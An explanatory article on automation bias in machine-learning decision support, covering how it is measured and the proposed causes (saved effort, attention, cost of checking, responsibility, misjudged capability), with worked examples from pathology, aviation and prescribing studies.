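# Causes of automation bias in machine-learning decision support

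## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts the advice. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, and researchers now look for it wherever people use decision-support systems. These systems give a person a prediction, score or recommendation but leave the final decision to that person. In machine-learning decision support, the advice comes from a model that learned from past examples. Nobody wrote down the rule behind a particular answer, and the user often has no quick way to check whether the answer is right.

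In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around a task from pathology. A pathologist looks at a stained slice of tissue and estimates what percentage of the cells are tumour cells. The percentage matters because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and direct DNA sequencing requires about 25%. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and they often disagree. A program that detects cells and calculates the percentage could help.

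Suppose the true share is 20%, the pathologist's own estimate is 20%, and the program gives 40%. If she writes down 40%, she makes a commission error: she acts on wrong advice from the system. The laboratory may then test a sample with too little tumour DNA, which can produce a false negative. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the program might outline the tumour cells it has found but leave out a cluster in one corner, and the pathologist misses the cluster too because she is looking at the outlines. Omission errors are harder to study than commission errors because the screen shows no wrong claim that she could dispute.

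Two broader terms are over-reliance, which means accepting advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance, which means rejecting advice that one should have accepted.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The idea comes from cockpit research in the 1990s. The aviation industry and its regulators had pushed for more automation to reduce human error, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in a programme with NASA's Ames Research Center, asked whether the new aids caused errors of their own. Mosier and her colleagues defined automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of advice in hiring). A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The same definition separates omission errors from commission errors. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on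 five of the programme's studies, Skitka warned that aids meant to remove human error might instead create new types of it. Medical researchers later applied the concept to clinical software. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, the bias persists with newer AI tools. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that the fluent prose of generative models makes the bias stronger, but found no study that tested this directly.

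Automation bias is easy to confuse with related ideas such as complacency, which is a failure to monitor an automated system. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate subjects, and the review proposed a single model for both. The overlap is easiest to see in omission errors, since a pathologist who never looks in the corner of the slide has stopped monitoring. It is less obvious when she sees the contrary evidence and still writes down the program's number.

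Algorithmic bias is a property of the system, whereas automation bias lies in how people handle its output. A program that misreads slides from one group of patients more often than slides from another is algorithmically biased even if every pathologist ignores it. The hiring study distinguishes the two biases for this reason, although they can combine. Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias, in that people discount advice because it comes from an algorithm and so under-rely on it.

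### Judging twice

The main experimental design asks participants to judge each case twice, first unaided and then after seeing the software's advice. The first judgement is needed because a final answer that matches the advice does not reveal what the person would have decided alone. Researchers often call this a judge-advisor design, with the human as judge and the software as advisor. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used a sequential procedure.

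Rosbach and colleagues ran a version with a pause of at least two weeks between rounds. In the first round, their 28 participants, nearly all practising pathologists, estimated the tumour-cell percentage on 20 image patches. In the second, they assessed the same patches with the program's estimate and cell detections displayed. Half of the patches in each round had a ten-second countdown. The program was a working image-recognition model, so its mistakes were not scripted. It detected cells very accurately on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the others.

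The pause lets memories of the first answer fade, but some of the changes that look like deference to the program may be ordinary inconsistency. Estimates by eye vary, so a pathologist who looked at the same patch twice without the program would sometimes give an estimate on the other side of 25%. No group in the experiment did the second round unaided to show how often this happens. Showing the advice seconds after the first answer largely avoids this problem, but the participant has just committed herself to an answer, which may make her harder to sway than she would be at work.

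When researchers record a person's judgement before and after seeing the advice, they can count negative consultations, in which a correct first judgement changes to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues took this measure from *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). They scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. They counted a negative consultation when the person's first estimate was correct but the program's estimate and the person's final estimate were both wrong.

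Counting switches suits decisions with two possible outcomes. A percentage can also move part of the way, and for that researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers. With first estimate I, advice A and final estimate F:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

If the pathologist first estimates 40%, the program gives 60%, and she settles on 50%, she has moved halfway to the program's estimate, and the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 10/20 = 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had moved to 60%.

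The formula can give weights below 0 or above 1. If the program's estimate is 60%, a pathologist who drops from 40% to 35% gets a weight of −0.25, and one who overshoots from 40% to 70% gets 1.5. Many researchers clip such values to 0 and 1, which hides the most extreme reactions. If the program's estimate equals the pathologist's initial one, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that divides the size of her change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance between her final estimate and the advice. This variant always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. The drop from 40% to 35% scores 5/30, or about 0.17, which looks like mild acceptance of the advice even though she moved away from it.

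On this variant the pathologists averaged 0.51. A regression on all 560 aided estimates gave a similar result, with a coefficient of 0.55 for the pathologist's own first estimate and 0.44 for the program's. A weight near 0.5 does not prove bias. Someone who receives independent advice about as good as their own judgement does well to average the two, which gives a weight of exactly 0.5. In older experiments on advice, people moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice. The pathologists' estimates still moved toward the program's when its advice was poor, though less strongly, and this is better evidence of bias.

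The weight of advice also does not show whether a decision changed. The pathologist who moves from 40% to 50% is still well above the sequencing threshold, so the patient gets the same test. Another pathologist starts at a correct 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30%. Her weight is also 0.5, but her estimate has crossed the threshold, changing a correct decision to a wrong one, which is a negative consultation.

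To measure omission errors, experimenters have to compare people who have the aid with people who do not, because when the system gives no prompt there is no advice to move towards. Skitka did this with 80 undergraduates and a simulated flying task on a desktop computer, in which they tracked a target, followed a map and watched four gauges. Half of the students had a scripted monitoring aid, with no machine learning in it, that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

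Skitka had told the aided students that their gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not, so following the aid when it contradicted the gauges was always a mistake. Pathologists have no infallible reference to check a program against. If the program is right more often than the pathologist, deferring to it on a hard slide can be sensible, even though it sometimes leads to an error. Counting negative consultations doesn't distinguish such errors from those caused by a failure to check.

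The same experiment shows why average performance is a poor measure of the bias: an aid can raise the average while causing new errors. Over all 100 events, the aided students responded correctly 88.67 times on average, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

### The denominator problem

The rate of harmful switches depends on the denominator. Suppose a pathologist must decide whether the tumour share is above or below 25% on each of 100 slides, and the program is wrong on 10 of them. She is right at first on 8 of those 10, but switches to the program's wrong answer on 4 of the 8. Those four switches are 4% of all slides, 40% of the slides the program got wrong, and 50% of the slides where the program was wrong and she was right at first.

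| Divide by | Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 4 / 100 | 4% | How often does wrong advice spoil a correct judgement in the whole workload? |
| Cases with wrong advice | 4 / 10 | 40% | How often does a wrong output spoil a correct judgement? |
| Opportunities: wrong advice and a correct first judgement | 4 / 8 | 50% | How often does the user give way when she had the right answer? |

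On the remaining two wrong-advice slides, the pathologist was wrong from the start, and since there are only two possible answers, she already agreed with the program. If she keeps those answers, she agrees with wrong advice on 6 slides out of 10, and a study that defines over-reliance as agreement with wrong advice would report a fourth figure, 60%.

If the same pathologist used a worse program, wrong on 30 slides out of 100, and behaved as before, she would be right at first on 24 of the 30 and switch to the wrong answer on 12 of those. The rate over all cases would triple to 12%, although her susceptibility had not changed and the other two rates stayed at 40% and 50%. The rate over all cases depends on both the quality of the software and the behaviour of the user, so a reader who compares two such rates may mistake a worse model for a more susceptible user.

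Published rates of automation bias are easy to misread because they depend on which assessments are counted. Rosbach and colleagues found 38 negative consultations, in which a pathologist abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice from the program, among 560 aided assessments. They reported this as a rate of about 7% and compared it with the 6% to 11% in the review by Goddard and colleagues. But the 560 include assessments where the program was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so the rate among assessments where a negative consultation was possible must be higher than 7%. Studies that use different denominators, or systems that err at different rates, can report the same 7% even if their users differ greatly in how often they give in to wrong advice.

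Harmful switches also need to be compared with helpful ones. In the pathology experiment, 67 assessments moved across the threshold to the program's side. Of these, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. For the same people and slides, however, the advice brought estimates closer to the true percentage. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points. The threshold count is more relevant for a laboratory deciding whether to sequence a sample, although 67 switches is a small number to draw conclusions from.

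### Agreement, trust and reliance

Studies and audits of deployed systems often have no first judgement to work with. All they can report is how often users agreed with the software. A high agreement rate sounds like evidence of automation bias, but two competent judges who look at the same slide will agree most of the time anyway. If the pathologist and the program are each right on 90% of slides, and their errors are unrelated, they give the same yes-or-no answer on 82% of them without either having seen the other's. (Both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%.)

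*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple calculation to show that how often people agree with an AI doesn't determine how accurate they are. In its pilot study, 121 lay participants each reviewed 12 loan applications with AI recommendations, 8 of which were correct. The same calculation applies to a pathologist who reviews 12 slides with a program that is right on 8, and who follows the program on 8. If she follows the 8 correct answers and overrules the 4 wrong ones, she is right on all 12 slides. If she follows all 4 wrong answers and only 4 of the correct ones, she is right on 4. Her agreement with the program is 66.7% in both cases, but her accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

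Raees and Papangelis describe trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour, the acceptance or rejection of its advice case by case. People's reliance does not always match their trust. A pathologist may think little of a program and still use its number because the queue is long, or she may think highly of it and overrule it on a particular slide. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a simple count of how often users switch their answers can measure this ability. The review excluded studies that measured only agreement, accuracy or switching, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Twenty of the 22 had novices as participants, so we can learn little about professionals even from the better-measured evidence.

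People's stated opinions of an aid can differ greatly from their behaviour. In Skitka's study, 94% of the aid's instructions were correct, but students estimated about 82%. Although they underestimated its accuracy, they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Someone who saw only their questionnaire answers would have expected them to be cautious.

Measuring appropriate reliance requires cases where the program is right and the user is initially wrong, as well as cases where the reverse is true. On the 100 slides above, the pathologist adopted the program's answer in half of the cases where she was right and it was wrong. Suppose she was also initially wrong on 20 of the 90 slides where the program was right, and adopted its answer on 15 of those 20. She then accepts good corrections 75% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time. The gap between these rates shows how well she tells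 good corrections from bad ones. It would be zero for a user who accepted everything or ignored the program entirely, since both rates would be 100% or 0%. The gap can also be small in a user whose trust score looks reasonable.

### The system's error and the user's acceptance

The 4% in the worked example is the product of three rates. The program is wrong on 10% of slides, the pathologist is right at first on 80% of those, and she switches to the program's wrong answer on 50% of the slides she first got right (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.04). The 50% comes closest to what automation bias means because it measures how often a person abandons a correct answer when the software is wrong, whereas the 10% describes only the software.

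Three proposed causes of automation bias in machine-learning decision support affect different parts of that product. The first is a mismatched objective, the quantity a model is trained to maximise or minimise. For example, a cell detector may score well on finding cells in general while the laboratory cares mostly about errors near 25%. The second is that the model leaves out social, cultural or political constraints that shape the real decision. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes the general problem of algorithms that become brittle, and may give misleading suggestions, because they cannot account for every relevant factor. The third is that users misjudge what the system can do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), instead groups the influences into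 users, technical design and organisations. The last group includes training and procedures, which none of the three proposals mentions.

A mismatched objective or a missing constraint mainly explains why a model's output is wrong. The same is true of the known source of error in the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues had trained their program on one set of breast-cancer images, and many of its mistakes came on patches from other collections. This explains the program's bad estimates but not the 38 occasions on which a pathologist who had been right ended up wrong, since other pathologists saw the same estimates and kept to their own. A mismatched objective or a missing constraint would be a cause of automation bias only if it made people more likely to accept a wrong output, for instance by producing errors that look plausible or that users cannot check. An experiment could test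 this by showing users equally wrong advice from models with different flaws and comparing how often those who were right at first accept the advice.

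## Why do people accept advice they could have checked?

People follow wrong advice even when they know the system makes mistakes, as Skitka's students did with their monitoring aid, so an account of automation bias has to cover such users. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms that could affect them. Accepting advice saves effort, the advice draws attention away from the raw evidence, checking takes time, and a machine that helps with a decision seems to carry some of the responsibility for it. None of the four requires a mismatched objective or a missing constraint, so they are alternatives to both as explanations of why people accept wrong advice.

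### Saved effort

Psychologists often describe people as cognitive misers, who spend no more mental effort on a decision than they have to. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) model this in *When Thinking Pays Off*, building on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. In their model, a user sees a recommendation and either accepts it or solves the case herself. A right answer brings her a benefit B and a wrong one a loss L, however she reached it. Solving the case also takes effort, c, which may be time or mental strain. The recommendation is right with probability P_AI, and she would be right with probability P_H if she solved the case herself.

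expected value of accepting = P_AI × B − (1 − P_AI) × L

expected value of solving = P_H × B − (1 − P_H) × L − c

She accepts when accepting is worth at least as much to her as solving, which simplifies to

(P_H − P_AI)(B + L) ≤ c

The left side is what her extra accuracy is worth to her, and the right side is the effort it takes.

Suppose the pathologist is right on 92% of slides when she makes her own estimate, and the program is right on 88%. B + L is 10 and c is 0.5, in the same arbitrary units. Her advantage is worth 0.04 × 10 = 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 of effort her own estimate takes, so she does better to accept the program's answer. She would defer to any program that trails her by five percentage points or less, because c / (B + L) = 0.05. If she accepts the program's answer on 1,000 slides, she can expect 120 mistakes instead of 80. In this model she knows both probabilities,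 so the extra mistakes don't come from misjudging her own accuracy or the program's. The incentive to defer shrinks as the stakes rise, but it disappears only if making her own estimate takes no effort.

Holstein and colleagues asked 180 online participants to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from a trained image classifier. Each person had five minutes for 30 images. The screen showed the classifier's label and its confidence, and participants either accepted the label or moved to another screen to choose their own. In the group that earned money only for correct answers, participants accepted the label without trying the image themselves in 50.5% of cases. Two other groups received part of their pay as a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves, and the rate was 13.0% in one and 19.9% in the other.

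These figures overstate how far people stopped relying on the classifier. In the group that could earn the bonus on every image, participants chose to solve and then entered the classifier's own label at a rate of 45.4%, compared with 17.3% in the group without a bonus. Some of them presumably agreed with the label, but others wrote that they did it to collect the money. The group without a bonus was also selective about when to defer, accepting 73.4% of labels on images where the classifier did better than people and 22.1% on images where people did better. The experiment is good evidence that payoffs change reliance, but weaker evidence for the inequality itself, because Holstein and colleagues measured mental workload only by a questionnaire at the end and so could not compare each choice with the effort it would have required.

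### Attention

In the model, the user weighs her options and decides not to look further. An aid may also change where people look without their deciding to look elsewhere, as the outlines on a pathologist's slide can. If people accept wrong advice this way, it is because they never took in the contrary evidence, not because they rejected it.

Skitka tested this with a written version of an earlier flight simulation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that in the original simulation, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine, and 75% did so, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that the flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, and Skitka varied the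 stated reliability of the computer, the stated reliability of the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport. She scored each choice +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges.

The average score was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave an average of −0.01. Skitka concluded that people who follow wrong instructions at a console probably did not check the other instruments, since people who see both sources side by side do not discount the gauges.

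That inference works by elimination, but the scenarios removed other things besides the need to look. The students did not have to keep an aircraft level, and they read each source's reliability as a percentage, which no cockpit provides. The group averages also concealed differences between students. In the aircraft scenario, individual averages clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer, even with all the evidence in front of them.

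In a later experiment, *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) recorded how participants used drug references in a simulated prescribing system that raised medication alerts. Fewer participants opened the relevant references when the system gave wrong advice than when they had no system. Participants also spent proportionally less time viewing references when they had the system's help, and those who viewed them less made more omission and commission errors. This evidence is more direct than Skitka's, but it doesn't show whether people overlooked the references or decided they weren't worth opening.

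### The cost of checking

Checking advice can take far less time and effort than solving the case, but it doesn't always. A reader can check a suggested spelling at a glance. A pathologist who wants to be sure of a program's tumour percentage has to count the cells, which is the work the program was meant to save her.

Suppose we extend the accept-or-solve model with a check that always reveals whether the program's yes-or-no answer is right. The check changes the outcome only when the program is wrong, so on average it is worth (1 − P_AI)(B + L). If B + L = 10 and the program is right on 88% of slides, the check is worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2, which justifies effort equivalent to 0.5. If the program is right on 99%, the check is worth only 0.1, and the same pathologist has reason to skip it. Users of a more accurate program therefore have less reason to look for its remaining errors. Romeo and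 Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, attribute a similar pattern to trust, which grows as a system proves accurate, but the pattern in this calculation does not depend on excess trust.

The main evidence that the difficulty of checking advice drives automation bias comes from comparing tasks across studies. Human-factors researchers had mostly treated the bias as a problem of multitasking, as when a pilot has to watch several instruments. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed research in human factors and healthcare and found the bias in single tasks too, typically diagnostic ones where it was hard to verify that the software was right. They concluded that cognitive load predicts the bias better than multitasking itself does. But the studies they reviewed reported the bias in very different ways, and few tested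 whether it was statistically significant against a control group. Diagnosis also differs from monitoring in many ways besides how hard it is to check the software.

Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, directly tested the effects of case complexity and interruptions by giving 120 final-year medical students a simulated prescribing system. Wrong advice clearly produced errors of both kinds, but contrary to expectations, neither complexity nor interruptions affected them. The result counts against a simple link between difficulty and bias. It counts less against the idea that the effort of checking leads people to accept advice, because a more complicated prescription need not make a particular drug harder to look up. Researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity, so it is difficult to say whether the reviewers and the experimenters meant the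 same thing by it.

In a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, described by Romeo and Conti, 731 people solved mazes with AI help, and explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos and colleagues explained this by proposing that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so they value an easy-to-use explanation more when the task is hard. If so, users who accept wrong advice may be willing to check it, but not when checking takes too much effort.

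### Responsibility

People often put less effort into a task when they share it with others (social loafing), and an automated aid might have the same effect as a colleague. In Skitka's first experiment, students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission and commission errors. However, she asked them after the task, when students who had missed several events had a motive to say that the aid was responsible for catching them.

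In her second experiment, she assigned 144 students to 48 one-person and 48 two-person crews. The co-pilot in each pair had to help monitor the instruments while working through multiplication problems. Across all conditions, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to how many of the aid's failures a crew caught. This could mean that each partner left the checking to the other, that both relied on the aid, or that the arithmetic kept the co-pilot too busy to help.

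If people check less because responsibility seems shared, holding them personally accountable should make them check more. Mosier and colleagues (1998) tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposed accountability had no significant effect on performance. Only later analyses found a link, and it was between performance and the accountability that pilots already felt. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and fly carefully, so the link is weak evidence of how accountability would affect other people.

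Kupfer and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, also found that stressing personal responsibility had no significant effect on how much people checked an AI dashboard's advice on choosing job candidates. In the first task, the 32 participants (of 93) who received this instruction spent an average of 54.5 seconds in the detailed part of the dashboard's second level, compared with 47.7 seconds in the control group. The standard deviation was larger than the average in both groups. A warning about system errors had a larger effect on checking.

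Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy, but their evidence is thin, consisting of the hiring experiment and an earlier judgement by Lyell and Coiera. Still, there is reason to expect little from telling participants that they are responsible, because this doesn't change B or L unless they expect someone to examine their mistakes and act on them.

Accountability can lead people to rely on a machine's advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many respondents did not think the tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of a decision. Doctors face similar pressure from NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A doctor who departs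 from its recommendations may attract attention as an overprescriber and could lose her licence.

The accept-or-solve model assumes that users lose the same amount for a mistake whether they followed the tool or overruled it. Suppose instead that a judge loses 5 points for a wrong decision if she overruled the tool but only 1 if she followed it, and gains 5 for any right decision. If the tool is right 88% of the time and she is right 92% of the time, as before, her expected score is 0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 1 = 4.28 if she accepts its advice and 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 5 = 4.20 if she decides for herself. She gains by following the less accurate tool even if her own analysis takes no effort. Although a defendant would see no difference, Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such cases as automation bias, because they come from institutional incentives and not from the judge's attitude to the tool.

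### Is "bias" the right word?

Whether the pathologist who accepts the 88% program is biased depends on the standard. Some philosophers understand a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. She makes no error by the norm of pursuing her own interests, since the extra accuracy is worth 0.4 to her and takes effort she values at 0.5. But if the difference between a right and a wrong decision is worth 100 to the patient, the extra accuracy is worth 0.04 × 100 = 4 to him, eight times the value of her effort. With these figures, her choice is bad for the patient whenever his stake exceeds 12.5, even with her effort counted in full. The gap can be just as wide in a benefits office, where an official may hear no more about a wrong refusal while the claimant loses an income.

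But the effort of checking can also affect other people. While the pathologist checks one slide, she cannot work on the next, and if patients are waiting, c includes the harm to them. Accepting good advice quickly may then be best for patients as a group, even if it is worse for one of them. A high acceptance rate in a busy laboratory therefore does not by itself show that anyone is worse off.

The usual definition of automation bias describes behaviour, and it applies to rational and irrational users alike. Jovchevski and colleagues want a narrower concept. They count an error as automation bias only if someone with the expertise of the role could have recognised contrary evidence with suitable effort, and they exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. This matches the ordinary sense that a bias is a fault in the person, but it means that researchers must decide how much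 work it is reasonable to expect before they can calculate the rate of automation bias from a table of errors. For most purposes the behavioural definition is more useful, provided that no one takes it to imply irrationality.

The right remedy depends on why people accept advice without checking it. A pathologist who does so because checking takes too much effort already knows that the program makes mistakes, so reminding her will not change her decision. Changing it would take easier checks, more time or a larger personal stake in the outcome.

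The rational account also has a weakness, in that it can fit almost any result. It can even explain why Skitka's students ignored gauges they knew to be perfectly accurate, which looks irrational. They took part for course credit, so the stakes may have been close to zero, and even a glance at the gauges took some attention away from the moving target they were tracking. Unless researchers measure c, B and L separately, they can always choose values that make acceptance look rational.

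The saved-effort account is at risk when a user works out her own answer before seeing the advice. She has already spent the effort, so c drops to zero, and under the inequality she should switch only if the program is at least as likely to be right as she is. Saved effort cannot explain why someone in that position abandons a correct answer for one from a system that she knows to be less accurate.

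### Mental shortcuts or too much trust?

Jovchevski and colleagues divide existing explanations into two families. In the first, people use advice as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence, whatever they think of the machine's abilities. In the second, people trust the machine more than its performance warrants, which can lead them to follow it even after seeing contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak when a user does not consult the evidence that contradicts the advice, and strong when the user has attended to that evidence and follows the advice anyway.

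One proposal is that users accept advice they could have checked because they misjudge what the system can do, which is close to saying that they trust it too much. If they accept it mainly as a shortcut, correcting those misjudgements will change little.

Several findings suggest that people follow advice as a shortcut rather than because they think highly of its source. Skitka's students underrated their aid but still followed it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that a further experiment by Skitka and her co-workers, from 2000, found only a weak link between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions. Romeo and Conti describe a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from an AI, but still relied on it.

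The clearest evidence for excessive trust comes from a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants in a trust game first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate, and then received advice on whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. These participants had already formed their own view, so following the advice saved them little effort. But they may have thought the AI knew something they did not, which would make some of the switching reasonable.

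Some of the 38 negative consultations in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues may have been weak bias, although Jovchevski and colleagues count these too as strong bias, because the pathologists had reached the correct answer by themselves. After the pause between rounds, a pathologist who no longer remembered her first estimate would have had to make a new one. Some pathologists may have written down a figure close to the program's without doing so.

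People who give up their own answer may often have little confidence in it, and deferring to a usually accurate system may then be sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that low confidence does not excuse people who have a specific reason to doubt the system's answer. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is creditworthy but is unsure, and the scoring system rates her as high risk. He knows that its training data contained too few people with irregular incomes like hers, but he defers because the system has generally served him well. The argument succeeds for the loan officer, but it doesn't apply to a user who can't tell which of the system's answers are bad.

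To tell whether shortcuts or excessive trust cause the errors, an experimenter would have to record what each participant looked at, how accurate they believed the system to be and how confident they were in their own answer. The experiment would also have to vary the effort of checking and participants' beliefs about accuracy independently. If shortcuts are the cause, making checking easier should reduce commission errors even when beliefs stay the same, and most errors should come from people who never opened the evidence. If excessive trust is the cause, errors should persist among people who have read the contrary evidence, and should fall when they learn the system's true accuracy.

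Romeo and Conti's review shows that research on AI systems is far from testing whether over-reliance comes from misplaced trust or from an effort to reduce mental load. They reviewed 35 experimental studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them from a single study of aircraft identification. They identify trust and task complexity as the predominant factors, which gives some support to both explanations. In a study of 223 dermatologists, trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. In a drone-control simulation with 30 participants, over-reliance could be interpreted as a way to reduce mental load rather than as misplaced trust.

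Three of the studies fit neither account well. In one, 124 police officers judged incident scenarios with recommendations that did or did not match their professional judgement, and they tended to accept the advice that matched. Romeo and Conti answer that such studies leave out people who follow wrong advice despite their stated reluctance, like the radiologists in Gaube's experiment. The disagreement is hard to resolve because most of the 35 studies measured only how often people agreed with incorrect recommendations. That measure gives the same score to a person who never looked at the evidence, a person who looked and deferred, and a person who had made the same mistake before the advice appeared.

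## How do users misjudge what a system can do?

In the accept-or-solve model, the pathologist knows exactly how accurate she and the program are. Real users have to estimate both, and a small error in either estimate can change the decision. Suppose her accuracy is still 92%, the program's is 88% and B + L is 10, but solving the case herself takes only 0.2 in effort. She should solve it, because her extra accuracy is worth 0.4. If she believes the program is right on 91% of slides, her extra accuracy seems to be worth only 0.1, so she accepts the program's answer. She also accepts it if she is right about the program but thinks her own accuracy is 89%.

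A false belief about what a system can do would directly explain why a user accepts a wrong output. To support this explanation, researchers have to show that users hold the belief, and that it leads them to follow wrong advice in cases where the desire to save effort would not be enough.

### Good runs and good averages

Users mostly learn about a system by working with it, and a run of correct advice is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. A program that is right on 88% of pathology slides has a 28% chance of getting ten in a row right. Even after 30 correct answers in a row, an error rate of nearly 10% is consistent with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. A pathologist also seldom finds out which answers were right, so what she remembers as a perfect run may include errors she accepted.

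Long runs of accurate output seem to go with more user errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. But the comparison doesn't show that a false belief about the system caused the errors, because a more accurate system also gives users less reason to check.

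A true belief about average accuracy can also mislead. Suppose 80% of the pathologist's slides resemble the images used to train the program, and it is right on 97% of those. The other 20% come from laboratories with different stains and scanners, and it is right on only 52% of them. Its overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.52 = 0.88. If she applies that figure to a slide from another laboratory, she overrates the program by 36 percentage points. The program in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues had a weakness of this kind. A model can give a percentage for an unfamiliar slide in the same format as for any other, so she may have no cue that the average doesn't apply.

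### Names and claims

A product's name or advertising can mislead people about what it can do before they have used it. CSET gives the example of Tesla, whose marketing suggests that its "Full Self-Driving Capability" might drive without human intervention. When CSET published its report in November 2024, the feature was a driver-assistance system that required constant supervision. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The US road-safety regulator later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

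Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent alerts and extra checks. The update came with an optional summary of the changes but no training. The regulator opened a new investigation in April 2024, partly into the update.

The crashes provide limited evidence about what drivers believed. Autopilot steers the car itself, so it is not a decision-support system, and the driver's error is usually a failure to monitor it. CSET also gives no measure of what the drivers who crashed believed, and one of its examples suggests a cause other than false belief. In the weeks before the 2016 crash, Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, tested Autopilot and wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls", which he acknowledged was not a recommended use. The product's name can hardly have misled him.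 He knew that the car needed his attention but became inattentive because it performed smoothly.

A study cited by CSET provides better evidence of a false belief. Drivers who had first used a more capable system tended to carry their trust over to other systems, which could be less capable.

### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) varied the claim about a system while holding its performance fixed, in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which some features were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each image. In most rounds they gave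 a first answer, received advice and could then change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn told participants that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. They randomized whether the advice was right, so the description gave no information about its accuracy. Participants still switched more often when they read that the adviser was well tested. When the advice was attributed to AI, the description made a substantial difference to people whose general trust in AI was above the median, but little difference to those below it.

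Horowitz and Kahn also predicted a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. They expected complete beginners to distrust AI, people with some knowledge to rely on it too much, and the best informed to rely on it about as much as they should. To test this, they combined a two-question quiz with questions about familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. The estimated rate of switching after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% and fell to 16% at the top.

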